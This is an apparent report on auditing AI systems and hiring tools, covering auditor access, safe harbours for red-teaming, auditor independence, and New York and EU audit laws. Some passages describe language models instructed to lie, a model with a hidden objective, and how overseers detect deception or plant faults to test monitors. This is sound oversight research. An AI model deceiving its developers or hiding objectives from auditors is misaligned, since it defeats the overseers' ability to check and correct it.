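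The second task, which the researchers tested on 1,500 small models, was to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different one. They scored the probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input 0.05.

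The third task was to detect lies by four large language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, and were sometimes told to deceive. The table gives the average scores on the same scale.

| What the probe could see | 100 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
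| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using thirty times as many examples therefore almost made up for the missing layer, but the best result required both the extra examples and the layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. With 3,000 examples, a probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035. These figures are averages, and results varied by model. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. An access rule based on tests of one model might therefore be wrong for another.

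These results weaken the general claim that a more rigorous audit needs deeper access. The supermarket's auditor would probably gain more from another year of applications than from the ranking tool's internals. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google made the much broader claim that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as comparing inputs with outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The fairness results give Google's claim some support when the audit measures averages, but the manipulation results show that outputs alone can be useless for checking a company's honesty.

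Goyal and colleagues did not test the strongest parts of the 2024 argument, which concern searching for rare failures, fine-tuning and reading the developer's records. They cite an earlier experiment in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary customer access did not. With the most data and full access, their lie detector's average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on to 0.67 on other kinds, and more access sometimes made the detector worse. An auditor could not safely use it to certify that a model is honest.

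An auditor and a company can negotiate partial access. If access to one hidden layer provides most of the benefit, the auditor may not need a copy of the weights, which companies most fear losing.

### Trade secrets, theft and privacy

A company cannot recall stolen weights, and each additional person or device with access gives thieves another way to get them. Even ordinary customer access carries some risk, since researchers have used it to work out features of closed models and extract training data.

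Trade secrets may be harder to protect than model weights, because an auditor can remember a training method without copying a file. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take such knowledge to competitors. Some secrets, such as the details of safeguards, would also be dangerous if leaked.

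People who use AI systems may have told a chatbot about an illness or pasted in an employer's confidential documents, and they did not agree to let an auditor read those conversations. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some data and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A company that withholds some information from an auditor may therefore be obeying the law.

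Secure rooms are a good way to reduce the risk of theft. Auditors can work at the company's premises on monitored devices and leave without a copy of the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a precedent for on-site work, as more than 300 experts from about 80 countries inspect nuclear facilities in person for it. Auditors can also work remotely by developing their tests on a mock model and sending them to the company to run on the real one. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried protected computing environments for evaluations, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

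Confidentiality duties are meant to stop auditors from disclosing what they remember. Contracts can make them liable for leaks, and a professional body could bar them from further work. Companies buying a competitor already use "clean teams", who read its secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. They concede that without legal backing, companies may find it harder to enforce secrecy on auditors than on their own staff.

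To protect users' privacy, an auditor can often work with totals or with samples from which the company has removed names. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise records that are too sensitive to share. These methods make the auditor more dependent on whoever prepares the material.

Publication is a separate problem. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to a company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI also accepted that a system can be auditable without its intellectual property being openly available. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. If the company has the final say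 over what to leave out, it can remove an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, though a regulator with the full report could at least check what was removed.

An auditor's access can be narrow even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers investigating OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

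Evaluators have since asked for much more access. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, called for the same access to systems, data and tools that a company's internal assessors have (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. These arrangements weaken the claim that companies cannot give deep access safely, but they are too new to show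 whether the safeguards work.

### Researchers without an invitation

Researchers who test a product uninvited usually have only a customer's account, which the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited many of the tests that reveal safety flaws. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, while he was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing images. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

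Researchers also risk lawsuits. In the United States, a company could sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Security researchers have faced such threats, and OpenAI argued in court that the New York Times' tests of its model amounted to hacking. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers sometimes choose safer topics or share findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who still do this work, so it gives little indication of how many others have given up.

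"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. A university or another outside body could approve researchers in advance.

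A criminal might pose as a researcher to gain legal protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, not who they claimed to be, and would not cover conduct that was already illegal. This answer is reasonable for lawsuits, which come after the conduct, but less convincing for account bans, because a company has to decide quickly whether someone asking for weapon instructions is testing the model or wants a weapon. Approving researchers in advance would help companies decide, but might exclude those without the right connections.

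OpenAI extended its existing protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the safe-harbour proposal. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours if auditors follow established good practice. That condition was hard to define in October 2024. At a workshop on outside evaluation held that month by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and others, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that software testers had rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, but AI researchers did not.

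### Access without control

A safe harbour does not help researchers who cannot afford to run the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. The study examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Only two, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by a team at South African universities, had both kinds of control and were rated highly independent. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others' resources reached partial independence at most. One of these teams tested OpenAI's models partly with free credits from OpenAI. The study's definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests, so some of this pattern follows from the definition.

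The same division appeared in joint tests by ten government-backed institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the institutes leading the exercise ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff, who had translated and annotated the Kiswahili material, were well placed to notice scoring errors but had little control over the tools. Canada's institute had no documented role in running models either, so national wealth does not fully explain who gets control. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

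Placing a few evaluators inside American AI companies would do little for these teams. Adan and colleagues recommend direct model access, several years of funding and the right to lead part of a joint test. An institute that wants to compare how often a model gives harmful answers in Kiswahili and English would probably benefit more from being able to run enough queries on each new version than from seeing the model's internals.

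## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

A company that commissions an audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee, sets the scope and decides what to publish. Each of these powers can bias the result, even if nobody lies. The auditor has a conflict of interest because its income depends on the company it audits.

A company can largely determine an audit's result by choosing the auditor. Suppose the supermarket chain asks two firms how they would test its ranking tool. One counts every applicant above the cut-off as selected, while the other counts only those on the first page, where recruiters look. Both firms describe their methods truthfully. If the chain knows that the first page holds mostly men, it can hire the first firm to get a better impact ratio, and firms with stricter methods lose business.

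The fee matters most when the auditor must make a judgment, such as whether a gap is serious enough to report as a failure. An auditor who hopes for another contract may favour the client without noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

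A company that sets the scope of an audit can steer the auditor towards the product or month with the fewest problems, and everything the auditor reports may still be accurate. The dates OpenAI chose for METR and Redwood, for example, left out the June warning.

A company that controls which audits are published can benefit from auditors' chance errors. Suppose a tool has a real fault that a competent audit misses one time in five. If the company commissions five separate audits and publishes only the most favorable, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one that misses the fault.

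### Enron and the reforms that followed

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, a US energy company, and sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in partnerships, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, which ended its auditing business, although the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

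The case can't prove that the fees caused the bad audits, but US lawmakers treated the conflict of interest as a serious part of the problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator favored making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

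Companies still pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. Formal safeguards required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

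Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

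- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

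Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. The table gives the approximate share of readings above the legal limit at that point, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Difference: false reports of compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

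The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had often reported figures just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new system, so the change did not come merely from using better firms.

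About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reduction came from the worst polluters. Honest reports put those plants at the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator usually saved closure warnings and power cuts for plants far above the limit.

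The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package worked for two years, but it cannot separate the effects of its four parts. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests this part helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

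### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat's old system, certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest while plants chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their readings. The same could happen with AI audits, although AI auditors may behave better because many publish under their own names and depend on their reputations. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to matter more in markets with few firms, but note that US financial history gives little reason to rely on reputation without oversight.

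Back-checks could work for some bias audits. A second auditor could recalculate the supermarket's impact ratio from the same records, or run the same pairs of résumés through the same version of the tool. This would expose invented or carelessly calculated figures, but it would not reveal whether the supermarket had withheld records.

No comparable measurement exists for whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Two competent teams may disagree in good faith, and paying them to agree would reward each for guessing what the other will conclude. A regulator could instead plant a known fault in a model and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which an overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices. This would be a good test of AI auditors' skill, but it would test their honesty only if they could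 not tell the planted case from a real client.

Random assignment would also need changes. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing much the same job. Far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model, and a random draw might send a specialist in discrimination to test for cyberattacks. An outside body could instead choose among auditors qualified for the risk being assessed. It might also keep the same auditor for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex work where an auditor needs time to learn about a client.

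The effect on pollution may be the hardest to reproduce. Gujarat's plants could not legally refuse an audit, and about 10% of those studied had their power or water cut off at least once in the year before the study began. An AI company that volunteers for an audit may face no penalty for a bad result, so an honest report might not change what it does.

### HireVue and audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu make the case against weak audits in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). HireVue's 2020 audit shows how audit-washing can happen even when the auditor is open about the limits of its work.

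HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. EPIC (2021), a US privacy group, says it had complained to the Federal Trade Commission a year earlier that these tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which carried out an audit in April and May 2020.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product line, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff and outsiders, including groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and reviewed HireVue's documents. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but said that the audit was not comprehensive and that the case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. ORCAA did not examine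 assessments built for particular employers. It checked whether the software's scores matched those of human reviewers or psychometric tests, which is different from predicting job performance. The published report gives no selection rates for any group.

HireVue released the results on 12 January 2021. Its announcement, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), quoted the favourable conclusion and described the product as "a representative pre-built assessment". That may be true of the ready-made products, but readers would not learn from it that the audit had left out custom assessments. A HireVue press release called the product "a representative use case", which is harder to reconcile with ORCAA's caveat. The announcement linked to the full report, though, so a determined reader could find the audit's limits. In *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), The Markup used the case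 to ask whether such audits reduce bias or are just good publicity.

In the same announcement, HireVue said it had stopped using visual analysis in new assessments. Zuloaga attributed this to research showing that visual analysis added little predictive power, while EPIC reported that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. ORCAA recorded that the phase-out had begun before the audit, so the audit was not the original cause.

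The audit prompted at least one useful discovery. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, which minority candidates gave more often, were a main cause. HireVue began scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap in referrals to human review. ORCAA did not report whether those candidates then did better or worse, and it relied on HireVue to say which fixes were complete.

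ORCAA ended by praising HireVue for volunteering and called the audit evidence that the company cared about fairness. ORCAA may well have been sincere, but an audit cannot establish a client's motives, and the client can use such praise in advertising. Two years later, HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, for an audit under New York City's law. In the headline, HireVue claimed that it "leads industry in fair and ethical hiring practice", although the announcement was about hiring the auditor.

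### Comparing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and companies to use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between AI companies and audit firms, and urge work on other ways to pay auditors. The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
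|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the auditor | The company cannot pick a lenient firm | The assigning body may choose badly or favour the industry |
| A central pool pays the fee | The fee no longer depends on pleasing the client | A fee set too low leads to superficial work |
| Auditors disclose financial ties | Readers can see the conflict | Readers cannot tell how much it affected the result |
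| Cooling-off periods | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer experts are available |
| Accreditation | Incompetent firms can lose their right to audit | Accredited firms still compete for clients |

Assigning auditors to companies and paying them from pooled fees have the strongest experimental support, but the Gujarat experiment tested them only as part of a package of reforms. Disclosure costs little and could start immediately. Readers of ORCAA's report would benefit from knowing the size of the fee and whether HireVue had promised more work, but neither fact would show whether the conclusion was right.

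Cooling-off periods rule out a larger share of qualified auditors in AI than in established professions, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. An audit firm could have a former employee explain a company's systems without letting that person help decide the audit's conclusions. This would preserve some expertise, though colleagues might still defer to the former employee.

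Accreditation means an official body checks whether an audit organisation is competent and follows the relevant standards. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements, including rules on impartiality, for bodies that certify AI management systems, the procedures a company uses to govern its AI. The certificate covers these procedures, not the company's ranking tool.

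Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. This improves on a one-off licence because the body could re-examine finished audits. Without access to the evidence behind them, though, it could check only the paperwork.

### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that treating auditors as either independent or not hides important differences. Their September 2026 proposal, designed for audits of AI agents, grades independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. One is who controls the auditor:

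- 0: the agent or its operators review their own work
- 1: another team in the same organisation does the audit
- 2: the audited company hires and pays a separate organisation
- 3: a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access

The second grade covers overlap between the auditor's AI tools and the audited system. If both use the same underlying model, they may share blind spots. The third covers evidence and is higher when the company could not have altered or invented the records unnoticed. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get 0 overall if it used the audited agent's own model and relied on the agent's account of what it did. By contrast, New York City's definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's own ties and interests.

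Ghanem and Al-Bander used a mathematical model to compare audit arrangements. In the worst case among four kinds of fault, an outside firm using the same AI model family as the audited agent caught and reported 8.9% of the faults the agent had missed. An internal team with different AI tools and better-protected records caught and reported 51.6%. These figures follow from the mathematical model's assumptions and do not measure real audits.

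The model favours auditors paid by the company by assuming they report 90% of the faults they find, compared with 100% for auditors appointed by a third party. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported readings above the limit only about a third as often as back-checkers found them, perhaps partly because some auditors never took the measurements. If AI auditors behaved at all similarly, changing who pays would matter much more than it does in the model.

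Publishing the three grades would still give a buyer more information than the word "independent" does. But the grades do not measure whether the auditor asked the right questions, and Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a high grade on a badly designed audit means only that its irrelevant findings are well supported.

### Can auditors build a profession?

Doctors and lawyers also take money from the people they serve, but they have to qualify and can lose the right to practise. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked in *Going pro?* whether people who check AI systems could build a similar profession. They interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who broadly agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience in managing risk. The interviewees disagreed on how to apply these skills and who should certify the people who have them. Some also worried that fixed standards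 would narrow what auditors examine.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, since someone who can audit a bank's lending model may know little about social media. They also call for a strong ethical culture and warn that certification is "not a silver bullet". The study drew on only 15 interviews, so it is better evidence of what practitioners disagree about than of how common each view is.

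Where the law does not require audits, Groves and colleagues want the field to show companies that audits serve their business priorities as well as accountability. This is realistic advice for finding customers, but it also encourages auditors to promise results that companies will like. Accountants already had examinations, licences and a code of ethics when Andersen, one of their most respected firms, failed as Enron's auditor. A professional body for AI auditors would protect a member who refuses to approve a bad system only if the company could not hire a more lenient auditor instead.

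## What did the first laws requiring audits produce?

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, requires audits of some automated hiring tools. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers have studied New York's law more closely, by counting the published audits, analysing their figures and interviewing auditors.

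### What New York requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Screening counts as such a decision, so the law can apply to a tool that only sorts applicants for a recruiter. It does not apply to a tool that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied. These details come from *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

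The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on how its recruiters use the tool as well as on the tool itself, and each employer judges this for itself. The supermarket chain needs an audit if its recruiters go mainly by the ranking, but a competitor may use the same tool without one if its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than the cover letter.

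An employer covered by the law may use a tool only if an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it in the past year. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Anyone who took part in developing, distributing or using the tool is also ineligible. The city does not approve auditors.

The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The employer must publish the ratios and underlying rates, the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, and the source of the data. At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify applicants who live in the city.

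*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) lists the fines as $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

This law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool under this law. But other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit. An employer with a bad result may therefore decide that risking the fine is safer than publishing.

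### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report.

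The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not have used such a tool, or might have judged its tool out of scope. It might not have heard of the law, or might still have been looking for an auditor. It might have sent notices by email, put the report where the students did not find it, or commissioned an audit and withheld the result. Only some of these explanations are lawful, and a job seeker cannot tell which one applies. Eighteen reports would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but only 9% if it covered 200. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

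They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied reports the students had missed, and one had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses.

That search took place only a few months after enforcement began, but published audits were still scarce a year later. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published a report. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new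 audit every year if the employer keeps using the tool.

Interviews with people in the industry suggest that avoidance explains part of the shortage. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

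That is direct evidence that some employers evaded the law, but it doesn't show how many did. Auditors also have a commercial interest in a broader law, and some of the *Auditing Work* researchers had commented publicly on the draft rules. Still, the auditors had seen unpublished results that were unavailable to outside researchers.

### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues found that nearly all of the 386 impact ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both can be true because the first finding is about individual ratios and the second is about whole audits. The reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each. If one ratio in 40 were below 0.8, scattered at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

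Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios for racial or ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, but none for sex alone. Auditors told interviewers that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below the four-fifths threshold for some group. Selective publication may therefore make the published results look better than the market as a whole. But many unfavourable ratios were published, so fear of lawsuits did not deter every employer.

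The published ratios are also less certain than they appear. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could affect selection rates. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* other applicants did not state their group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the tool rejected all of them, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected all of them.

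In the supermarket's audit, the tool selected 200 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, and 140 applicants did not state their sex. If all 140 were women, the women's selection rate could be from 15% to 27%, depending on how many of the 140 the tool selected. Dividing by the men's rate of 20% gives an impact ratio between 0.75 and 1.36, compared with the published 0.85.

With this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. These figures show how many published ratios are too uncertain to rule out a result below the threshold, not how many tools were biased.

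Some audits used data that could not reveal bias. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of real records. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores could not show how the tool would treat real people. In another, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

Audits that used real records also had problems. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several companies if the employer has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues think reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses. Someone applying to JetBlue could not tell how much of the result came from JetBlue's own applicants.

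The auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* had trouble getting data. The law requires the employer to obtain the audit, but it doesn't require the vendor, which often holds the records, to share them. Some auditors were refused data on the grounds of trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. Others described employers who had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. The city prohibits auditors from guessing these characteristics, but interviewees reported that some still inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women.

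An auditor can also follow the rules while choosing data that favours the client. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York lets the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied doing so. The employer must disclose the source of the data and should explain any limits on it, but a reader cannot check what the auditor left out.

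The interviewees also disagreed about what an independent auditor could do. Some saw no conflict in both advising and auditing a client, while others compared this to the consulting that US law restricts for financial auditors. Interviews also showed that some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor, which the city's guidance doesn't allow.

### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

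The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's December 2025 review called this enforcement "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. Applicants also need to know that an employer has used a tool before they can complain about it, and an employer that ignores the law may not have told them.

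The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. As with the back-checks in Gujarat, the second check found far more than the first. The 17 violations were not confirmed, but the comparison is good evidence that the city's checks were weak. It doesn't cover companies that had published no audit.

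The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints, review audits more rigorously and consult the city's technology office. It declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

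The refusal matters more than the number of accepted recommendations suggests, because handling complaints better will not reveal violations that applicants cannot see. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it did. If the Comptroller is right, the city could look for unaudited tools without a new law.

The clearest change in 2026 was within the department, where Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*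 reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. The added resources address the shortage the department had cited, but Levine's early priorities also included pricing and subscriptions, so the extra staff may not spend much time on hiring audits.

### The EU's platform audits

The Digital Services Act leaves companies much less room to decide whether it applies to them. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and these fall under the strictest rules. Each must have an independent audit at least once a year.

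The audit covers more than bias. The platforms have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning broad harms that could arise from how a service works. They must also explain how their recommender systems choose what people see, and offer an option that does not rely on profiling. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that auditors must assess compliance with all the DSA's obligations, and must do so to "a reasonable level of assurance" rather than a limited one.

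The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is anything other than positive, Article 37, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the report to recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company must then take the necessary measures to carry out the recommendations (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025).

Large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, and the reports appeared in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also lists first-round reports on Google Search, YouTube, Snapchat and Apple's App Store. Accounting firms have long checked whether companies follow their own procedures, but that experience does not necessarily equip them to test a recommender system. New York's audits mostly came from specialist firms such as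 Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI.

Criticism of the audits has focused on their methods. *Doing Audits Right?* deals with how auditors should sample content and judge whether it is legal. Auditors cannot read every post on a platform, so which posts they choose can determine whether they find a problem. For example, a random sample of TikTok videos might include almost none about self-harm, even if the app repeatedly recommends such videos to a small group of vulnerable teenagers.

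*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four first-round reports, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and argues that auditing the algorithms themselves would strengthen DSA compliance. The option to turn off profiling shows why this could help. An auditor can confirm from documents and screenshots that the option exists. To find out whether it works, the auditor could open several accounts, give them different viewing histories, turn off profiling and check whether the recommendations still differ.

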